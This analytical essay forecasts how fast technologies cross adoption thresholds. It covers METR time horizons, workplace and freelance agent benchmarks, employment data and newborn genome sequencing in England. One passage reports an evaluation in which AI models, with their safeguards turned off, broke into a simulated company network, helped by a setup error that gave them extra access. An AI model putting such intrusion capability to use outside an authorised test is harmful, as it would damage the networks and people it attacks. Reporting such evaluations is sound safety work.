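The choice of tasks affects the result more than anything else. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few machine-learning problems among them (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

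The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the assumed curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance was strictly better. *How to game the METR plot* objects that, with this kind of curve, a new model that solves just one more task will almost certainly continue the exponential trend.

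The trend has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which, at one doubling every 131 days, would shift the date when agents reach a given horizon by about five months. The check can't show whether the tasks resemble ordinary work.

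*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons instead of an exponential. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which suggested that progress might soon level off. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling when it is steepest. The best measured horizon at that time was about two hours, so if the curve passed near it, the ceiling would be around four hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was three times that, and even the low end of its range was above four hours. The fit also depended almost entirely on the latest models, because it minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves. A 10% error on a five-hour horizon counted more than 5,000 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute one. METR objects to such fits because small changes in the early part of an S-curve can produce very different ceilings.

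Doublings of the horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Yet when Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability on their own difficulty scale, the points almost matched METR's published chart. METR's trend may therefore describe growth in ability better than growth in task length.

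### From 10% to 90% success

For tasks of a fixed length, METR's formula gives the transition time directly. The log-odds have to rise by 4.39, from −2.2 to +2.2, and each doubling of the horizon raises them by β. Therefore

transition time = (4.39 ÷ β) × doubling time.

The flatter the success curve, the longer the transition, just as a wider spread of thresholds lengthens adoption.

One analysis of METR's results, which gave every model the same slope and corrected for errors in the human times, found that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. These horizons are 2.39 doublings apart and the log-odds differ by 1.39, which implies a β of 0.58. Raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90% then takes 7.6 doublings, or a 190-fold increase in the horizon. That would take 4.1 years if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 2.7 years if it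 doubles every 131 days, and 1.8 years if it doubles every 89 days.

These times apply to an average over many tasks of the same length, and a particular task can change from failure to success much faster. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, whereas METR's curve predicted about 60%. Someone whose work consists of one narrow task may therefore have much less warning than the formula suggests.

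### Thousands of workplace tasks

Mertens and colleagues found a far flatter curve. They had 41 language models attempt 12,078 examples of workplace tasks, covering 6,648 task types from a US government database of occupations. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings. These raters judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without editing, 50% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's.

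Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by only 0.27, or 0.081 per doubling, which is one-seventh of METR's slope. The effect was clearly different from zero in only 11 of 22 job families. In computing and mathematics it was −0.29 per tenfold increase, close to the average, so software work in general doesn't seem to explain why METR's slope is so steep. The kind of task and the way people score it probably explain more of the difference.

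With such a flat curve, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes 54 doublings. The researchers put the doubling time at 2.7 months, so the transition would take 12 years. They warn that this doubling time is misleading. It is shorter than any of METR's only because a small rise in a nearly flat curve moves the 50% point a long way. The success rate is easier to interpret. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, it rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

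The study avoids several problems that could have flattened the curve artificially. Most of its curves for individual models were no steeper than the combined curve, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Errors in the reported task times could explain the gap with METR only if a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. But the researchers included only tasks that language models could plausibly help with, put all necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. A job that takes someone several days but fits this format may lack many of the steps that cause agents to fail, such as finding the right file or noticing that an earlier step went wrong.

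The data also end in the third quarter of 2025, just before many programmers noticed a sudden change.

### November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described it as a slight improvement that "tips across an invisible capability line" and makes many harder coding problems solvable. Martin Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) quotes this description, as well as another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

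METR's estimates support the "slightly better" part. Between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, the longest horizon grew by 0.6 of a doubling, somewhat less than the trend since 2023 predicts. With a slope of 0.58, expected success rises from 74% to 80% on one-hour tasks and from 48% to 56% on four-hour tasks. Three months later, Opus 4.6 brought a larger increase, raising expected success on four-hour tasks to about 71%, though its horizon is very uncertain.

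A small improvement in an AI agent's success rate can change whether programmers use it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer must also do the task by hand. At 74% success, using the agent takes slightly longer on average than working by hand. At 80%, it saves an average of three minutes per task, so a programmer who wants to save time would hand over every such task. The switch is sudden, but the benefit is small at first. Programmers who check faster would have switched earlier, so many people would switch at once only if they had similar thresholds or some other reason to change at the same time.

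Fowler suggests that the Christmas break gave people who were usually too busy to experiment a couple of weeks to try the new models. Adoption may therefore have jumped partly because programmers had time to test an improvement that had been building for months.

Company revenue is a rough measure of usage. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. The growth rates in the report imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue more than tripled over the two quarters around the November release, then grew even faster in the spring. This is consistent with many programmers adopting agents after November. But the figures cover all of Anthropic's customers, and it is unclear without monthly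 data whether growth changed in November or was already accelerating.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole projects that companies or individuals had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

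| Result | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About 21% | −1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The gap between the two lower results is about as large as the gap between the two higher ones in percentage points, but more than twice as large in log-odds. A client who wants finished projects cares about the percentage, because each extra point is one more usable project in every hundred. Log-odds are more useful for comparing the pace of progress between tests, because a model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its success rate but gained only two percentage points.

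| Test | Period | Rise in log-odds per year | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | 2024 to 2025 | 0.36 | 12 years |
| METR's tasks, long-run trend | 2019 to 2025 | 1.1 | 4.1 years |
| METR's tasks, recent trend | 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | About 3 | 1.4 years |

Agents improved about eight times as fast on the index as on the workplace tasks. Part of the difference could be real acceleration, since the two periods don't overlap. The tasks are also very different. Many of the freelance projects in the index require an agent to produce and edit files. The workplace study excluded tasks like these, so agents that learned to use file-editing tools would have improved much more on the index. The rate for the index is calculated from only two points, and the second is the developer's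 own result for its model at a high-effort setting.

### From no successes to every run

The change in cybersecurity was even sharper. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

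Part of the jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring, because breaking into a network takes many steps that all have to work. A small number of runs can also exaggerate the change. If each model had ten runs, for example, a model with a 26% chance of success would fail all ten about 5% of the time, and a model with a 74% chance would succeed in all ten just as often. Going from 26% to 74% raises the log-odds by only 2.1, which would take about eight months at the pace at which scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen.

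The test was also easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the models did original security research to get in, and nobody had deliberately left them a way through. A defender who watched only the institute's tests on the hardest network would have seen no partial successes to extrapolate from.

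### Shorter horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI agents can do and how quickly they are improving. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

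The success curve complicates this comparison. An 80% horizon can be very short on messy work even when agents are often useful. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, models could do 90-minute tasks with 60% success, but the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's slope, this alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. That reduction would account for a good part of Naam's gap, but far from all.

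When Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. An agent can match a professional on 41% of freelance projects and still not be ready to replace a colleague. A freelance project usually comes with a clear description and a definite end, whereas an employee also has to work out what needs doing.

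### The questions Jones stopped getting

In Jones's account of Anthropic, 80% of the questions from new staff stopped reaching experienced colleagues within six months in 2025, before the November release. METR's recent trend gives a rough check on how much of this change the model's improvement could explain. At that pace, the log-odds of success rise by 1.2 in six months. If Claude could answer 80% of the questions at the end, it could already have answered about 55% at the start. Going from 10% to 80% would have taken 18 months.

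Better answers alone therefore probably don't explain the speed of the switch. New staff also had to discover that Claude could help, and that knowledge can spread quickly through an office. They risked very little by trying, because they could still ask a colleague if Claude's answer was unsatisfactory. If asking Claude takes one minute and asking a colleague takes ten, asking Claude first saves time on average once it can answer more than a tenth of the questions. Jones's colleagues also worked for the company that made Claude, so they had easy access to it and more reason than most people to use it.

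Claude answered 30,000 questions a month, but experienced staff received only about 3,200 fewer than before, an 80% drop from 4,000. If demand for their help would otherwise have stayed the same, only about one in nine of Claude's answers replaced a human one. The rest were answers to questions that people had not previously asked their colleagues, perhaps because they didn't want to interrupt them.

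Jones's figures are plausible for answering colleagues' questions, but they come from a single company and cover only part of a job. Answering a question takes little time, needs no access to other people's files and rarely does much harm if the answer is wrong. Most of the work in the freelance and workplace tests is harder to delegate to an agent.

### Early effects on jobs

Employment has changed much more slowly than either capability or use. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying people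 off, and names AI as a possible cause.

Any early effect is most likely to appear among young workers, because a company can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Horse breeders similarly cut back on breeding years before most farm horses disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees.

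Canadian data are less consistent with an AI effect. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak labour market could therefore explain much of the decline.

The dates also make it hard to blame agents for the whole change. The French decline began in late 2022 and the American one in spring 2023, when GPT-4's horizon on METR's tasks was under four minutes. Agents that could do hours of work arrived only in 2025. Some employers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve, and simple chatbots may have saved enough time to affect hiring in some jobs. But if agents are now replacing workers nearly as fast as they are improving on freelance projects, most of the effect would be too recent for these studies to measure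 well.

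## Conditions that separate gradual from abrupt transitions

The transitions in the eight cases took from a few months to half a century. The table lists conditions that might explain the difference. Medical DNA reading has two rows because the prenatal blood test spread almost at once, while height prediction improved over more than a decade.

| Case | Speed of trend | Spread of thresholds | Moving rival | Bottlenecks | Self-reinforcing adoption | Workarounds or sharing | All-or-nothing use | Observed transition time |
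|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing in research | 44% a year, with a break in 2008 | Very wide | Little | Analysis, patient records | Weak | Exomes, chips, low coverage | No | Nearly two decades of new uses |
| Prenatal blood test | Reading cost fell 99% in under four years | Narrow among high-risk women | None | Licence | Little | Few | No | 86% uptake in the first five months |
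| Height prediction | Samples doubled every 2.4 years | Wide | None | Finding volunteers | None | Chips | No | About 15 years, by formula |
| Farm tractors | Prices nearly level after the mid-1920s | Wide | Cheaper horses, then higher wages | Unsuited to row crops | Weak | Hired tractors | No | 32 years |
| Chess programs | 50 rating points a year | Wide across all players | Almost none | None | None | Humans teamed with engines | In long matches | 15 years for one grandmaster, 49 for all players |
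| Solar panels in Pakistan | 17% a year | Unknown | Dearer grid power | Import limits | Word of mouth, shared grid costs | Small systems | No | From 10% to 28% of electricity in two years |
| Electric cars | 16% a year for batteries | Wide | Petrol prices and taxes | Choice of models, charging | Disputed | Plug-in hybrids | No | Nine years in Norway; stalled at 10% in the US |
| Language-model skills | Compute grows four- to sixfold a year | Wide across skills | None | Model design | None | Checking for errors | Often | Up to two years for three-digit addition |
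| AI agents at work | Time horizon doubles every 89 to 196 days | Wide across tasks | Little so far | Checking, missing context | Word of mouth | Help from colleagues | Often | 1.4 to 12 years, projected |

The last column mixes market shares, test scores and projections, so only large differences in it mean much.

### What each condition explains

A fast trend doesn't guarantee a fast transition. Sequencing costs fell much faster than battery prices, yet new research uses for sequencing kept appearing for nearly two decades, while Norway switched to electric cars in nine years. This is probably because the thresholds for sequencing were spread so widely. Speed is more useful for comparisons within a single case. On METR's tasks, for example, the recent pace of progress cuts an agent's transition time by more than half.

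The spread of thresholds explains the contrast between the two medical uses. High-risk pregnant women in the Netherlands had similar needs, whereas the genetic variants that affect height differ widely in the size of their effects. Spread also explains why people disagree about whether a change was sudden. Chess programs overtook one grandmaster in about a third of the time they needed to pass the whole range of players. An AI model can go from failing to succeeding at one narrow task while its average over thousands of tasks rises slowly. A forecaster therefore sets part of the spread by choosing what to forecast. But differences between drivers are unlikely to explain why electric cars became dominant in Norway and stalled in the United States, because taxes and the choice of models differed so much between the two countries.

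Changes in the rival that a technology is replacing account for much of Pakistan's solar boom and some of the tractor's late success, but for little in chess, where human players hardly changed. The switch itself can also raise or lower the rival's price. Horses became cheaper as American farmers gave them up, because the animals were already alive and their owners had to take what buyers would pay. The lower price gave other farmers a reason to wait. Pakistan's grid power becomes more expensive as customers leave, because power stations have contracts that guarantee their payments, and the rising price gives the remaining customers a reason to leave too. A forecaster should find out which way the rival's price will move as it loses customers. For instance, if AI agents push down pay for the work they can do, human workers will stay competitive for longer and the switch will slow.

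Bottlenecks can make a transition slower or more abrupt. Staff and analysis costs slow the spread of sequencing in hospitals, and no single decision can remove them. The Dutch licence, by contrast, removed the last obstacle for thousands of women on a single day. The Farmall tractor also removed an obstacle, but the switch from horses still took decades because farms varied widely and healthy horses could keep working. Removing a bottleneck causes a sudden change only if the cost has already fallen below most users' thresholds, as it probably had for the Dutch test.

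None of the eight cases clearly shows a jump driven by feedback. Word of mouth probably sped up the spread of solar power in Pakistan and of Claude at Anthropic, and researchers still disagree about electric cars. Chess programs and language models improved steeply on some measures without any feedback from adoption, so a steep curve is poor evidence of feedback.

A cheap partial version of a technology tends to lengthen a transition, as when workarounds such as exome sequencing made the spread of sequencing more gradual. A way to avoid a large fixed cost tends to shorten the transition. For example, renting and sharing machines can bring farms' adoption thresholds closer together.

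All-or-nothing use explains the steepest changes in test scores and part of the jump in AI agents' success at breaking into a simulated network. Workarounds make change more gradual. An agent's progress can be abrupt on an unaided test but gradual in an office where people can correct its mistakes.

### Three kinds of suddenness

A sudden change can come from a break in the cost trend, from a steadily falling cost crossing closely grouped thresholds, or from feedback between adopters. All three can produce the same sales chart, but each requires a different forecast.

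In a break, the cost itself starts falling faster, as sequencing costs did in 2008. Past prices don show this in advance, so a forecaster has to look for a different method that already works somewhere. Second-generation sequencing machines, for example, date from 2005, more than two years before they appeared in the cost figures. For solar panels, the warning in 2023 was that Chinese factories were making more than they could sell, though a glut may lower prices only temporarily, without changing the long-run rate of decline. A forecast should include a possible break as an alternative cost line with its own probability.

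When a steadily falling cost crosses users' closely grouped thresholds, adoption changes abruptly even though the cost trend stays a straight line. A forecaster can look for this grouping in advance by studying the users. If they all do the same job, pay similar amounts for the existing way of doing it and would face similar switching costs, their thresholds are probably close together. Low early sales are not evidence against a sudden switch, because hardly anyone buys early when thresholds are this close. The forecaster should predict a short transition and treat its date as uncertain.

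Feedback is harder to detect, but a temporary price cut can help reveal it. When the price goes back up, sales should return to their old level if users have fixed thresholds, but stay high if the cut has pushed the market past a feedback jump. Electric car sales fell sharply in Canada, New Zealand and the United States after subsidies ended, so those markets had probably not made such a jump. Sales should be compared only after the effect of people rushing to buy before the deadline has worn off, and even then they could stay high simply because people have learned about the product. A forecaster who suspects strong feedback should give separate probabilities for take-off and stagnation, because averaging them would predict a middle outcome that is unlikely to happen.

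Transitions often have more than one of these causes. Pakistan's solar boom combined an unusually fast fall in panel prices with word of mouth, and the Dutch blood test involved both closely grouped thresholds and the removal of a bottleneck.

### A forecasting procedure

These distinctions suggest a procedure for any threshold that a technology has not yet passed:

1. Name the use, the place and the level of adoption precisely enough that someone could later check the forecast.
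2. Estimate the median threshold price and the spread from what users pay for the existing alternative and what the new technology would add.
3. Project the full cost of use and the rival's cost separately, and allow for events that would move both.
4. List the costs and permissions that the trend won't affect, and note which of them a single decision could remove.
5. Test for feedback by asking whether each adopter makes the technology cheaper or more useful for others, or makes the rival more expensive.
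6. Report a range of dates, including the chance that the change never happens, and identify the assumption that moves the range most.

### Sequencing every newborn

Hospitals in rich countries prick nearly every newborn's heel and test the blood, mostly for chemical signs of disease. US guidelines recommend testing for 66 conditions, while the United Kingdom tests for 10. Genome sequencing could add hundreds more. *Screening babies' genomes could save lives. Here's how it would work* (Rentia, 2026) describes an Australian girl whose genome revealed a dangerous immune disorder. She had a bone-marrow transplant at six months and recovered.

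No government yet requires sequencing as the first test for newborns, according to *Integrating the Genomic Revolution into Newborn Screening*. England's Generation Study is sequencing 100,000 babies to look for more than 200 treatable conditions. Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026) reports that the study had recruited 52,000 by March 2026. Florida has a five-year pilot of the same size, and a federally funded American project plans to sequence 30,000 babies over three years.

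England has the clearest official plan, so the event to forecast is its health service routinely offering whole-genome sequencing to every newborn. Parents would still have to consent, as a minister confirmed in Hansard's *Genome Screening* (2025). Sequencing every newborn in the world is much further off. About 130 million babies are born each year, and The Economist's *Should every baby's DNA be sequenced?* (2026) estimates that only around 40 million get even conventional screening.

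An independent evaluation, UCL's *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025), puts the cost at £1,208 per baby. According to Omnicuris' *Genomic newborn screening costs analysis*, this covers every step from recruiting parents to confirming a suspected condition. Without the recruitment and consent work that only a research study needs, the cost would be £963. Sequencing accounts for about £700 of that, and interpretation, staff and everything else for about £260. In the United States, the GUARDIAN study initially spent just under $1,000 per child on sequencing and analysis alone.

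In UCL's early data, babies with a confirmed condition cost hospitals about £187 a month more than babies with a clear result. Because so few babies have a confirmed condition, this adds only about £8 per baby screened in the first year, excluding critical care. More worryingly, babies with clear results had up to four times as many outpatient appointments as similar children outside the study. This may be because families who volunteer use hospitals more. But babies with clear results make up over 99% of those screened, so if screening caused even a small part of the difference, follow-up costs would rise considerably.

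### What price would be low enough?

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. In *Estimating the value of genomic newborn screening in England*, Lee, Stawowczyk and colleagues (2026) calculated how many QALYs screening would have to gain to justify its cost. If screening costs £1,200 per newborn, a QALY is valued at £51,000 and 0.44% of babies are affected, screening would have to gain an average of 5.4 QALYs per affected baby. If only 0.341% are affected, it would have to gain 6.9.

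Their calculation can be reversed to give a threshold price:

threshold price = share of babies flagged × QALYs gained per flagged baby × value of a QALY.

By March 2026 the Generation Study had returned 36,000 results and flagged 128 babies, or 0.36%. At that rate, the threshold price rises by about £180 for each QALY gained per flagged baby, counting false alarms as no gain. The table assumes that the sequencing part of the £963 falls by 12% a year from 2025, as NHGRI's cost per genome did from 2015 to 2022, and that the rest stays constant.

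| Average QALYs gained per flagged baby | Threshold price | Year the cost falls that low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £907 | 2026 |
| 4 | £725 | 2028 |
| 3 | £544 | 2032 |
| 2 | £363 | 2040 |
| 1 | £181 | Never |

If the average gain is one QALY, screening would be too expensive even if sequencing were free, because the other costs exceed the threshold. On the same assumptions, the routine cost per baby would halve around 2034. Wendy Chung, who leads GUARDIAN, also expects the cost of newborn sequencing to fall by at least half eventually, partly because computers will do more of the interpretation. That automation would reduce costs that the table treats as fixed.

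Nobody knows which row is right. *Evaluating whole genome sequencing for rare diseases in newborn screening* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2025) found little high-quality evidence and concluded that the cost-effectiveness of newborn sequencing is unknown. In the Generation Study, children with confirmed conditions had a quarter as many hospital admissions as children with similar conditions diagnosed in the usual way. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of screening, since doctors usually find these conditions because a child is already ill.

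The number of babies flagged also depends on which conditions a programme screens for. Rentia reports confirmed findings in 2.7% of the first 15,000 babies in GUARDIAN and 1.6% of those in Australia's BabyScreen+, several times England's rate. Some of these conditions need only simple precautions, such as avoiding certain foods and medicines in G6PD deficiency. Screening for more conditions finds more babies but may lower the average benefit.

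### The rival and the remaining obstacles

Sequencing would probably supplement the heel-prick test rather than replace it, so the main alternative to sequencing is adding more conditions to the existing test. Conventional screening costs $50 to $150 per baby in most rich countries, according to *The new frontier of newborn screening*. Adding a condition can cost very little. *A Modular Genetic Approach to Newborn Screening* describes a German laboratory's test for spinal muscular atrophy (a muscle-wasting disease) and two other disorders. The test costs €2.52 per baby in materials and technician time.

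England is already improving the cheaper screening that competes with sequencing. In July 2026 the government announced that it would screen every baby for spinal muscular atrophy (Department of Health and Social Care, *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth*, 2026). Lee and colleagues cite the disease as an example where early treatment brings large gains. Each time a cheap test covers such a disease, sequencing adds less, so its threshold price falls along with its cost. Chung expects programmes to add genes one at a time or in small groups, which could continue for years without anyone sequencing whole genomes.

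Machine capacity is unlikely to be the main bottleneck in sequencing every newborn. England has about 550,000 births a year, and ten of the largest machines now on sale could read that many genomes. Money and people are harder to find. At £963 per baby, sequencing would cost about £530 million a year, and hospitals would need staff to interpret results and support families. *Newborn screening and genomics* (Stark, 2025), written by one of the leaders of BabyScreen+, reports that the study returned results in 13 days on average and had to collect only 3% of samples again, but it covered 1,000 babies, and 300,000 are born in Australia each year.

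Sequencing more babies should show which variants cause disease, but the findings could raise or lower the value of screening. Early studies, which mostly began with families in which someone was already ill, suggested that more than 90% of people with harmful variants in the gene RB1 develop retinoblastoma, an eye cancer. The Economist reports that when researchers searched large health databases instead, fewer than a third of adults with such variants had ever had the cancer. Better data can therefore show that a screening programme would worry many parents whose children would have stayed healthy.

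### A range of dates

The Generation Study should finish sequencing by summer 2027, according to a minister's written answer (Merron 2026, in *Genomics*). The UK National Screening Committee will then recommend either routine screening or more research. The government says every newborn could have access by 2035 if the evidence is good and the money is available. Stark estimated in December 2025 that standard programmes would first need another ten years of research, which also suggests about 2035 as the earliest realistic date.

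A reasonable forecast is that England has a 10% chance of offering sequencing to every newborn by 2032, an even chance of doing so by about 2038, and a 25% chance of still not doing so in 2050. These odds are a judgement. Starting by 2032 would require a favourable recommendation in 2028 or 2029 and about three years to build the service. A small health gain, a shortage of money or steady improvement in the heel-prick test could delay it.

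Once the government decides to go ahead, the switch could take only a few years, because one buyer sets the threshold for the whole country. It would probably be slower in the United States, where each state runs its own programme, and in China, where *Progress and Prospects of Newborn Screening in China* reports that families usually pay for genetic screening themselves. Neighbouring families there can have very different thresholds.

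The weakest assumption is the average health gain per flagged baby. Lowering it from four QALYs to two moves the break-even date from 2028 to 2040. If the gain is three QALYs, doubling the yearly fall in sequencing costs from 12% to 24% brings the date forward by only four years. UCL will update its cost estimate in 2027 and complete its final analysis of the babies' health by March 2028. But the study looks for conditions likely to appear in the first five years of life, and the last babies to join won't turn five until 2032. The committee may therefore have to choose between deciding on incomplete evidence and waiting several more years.
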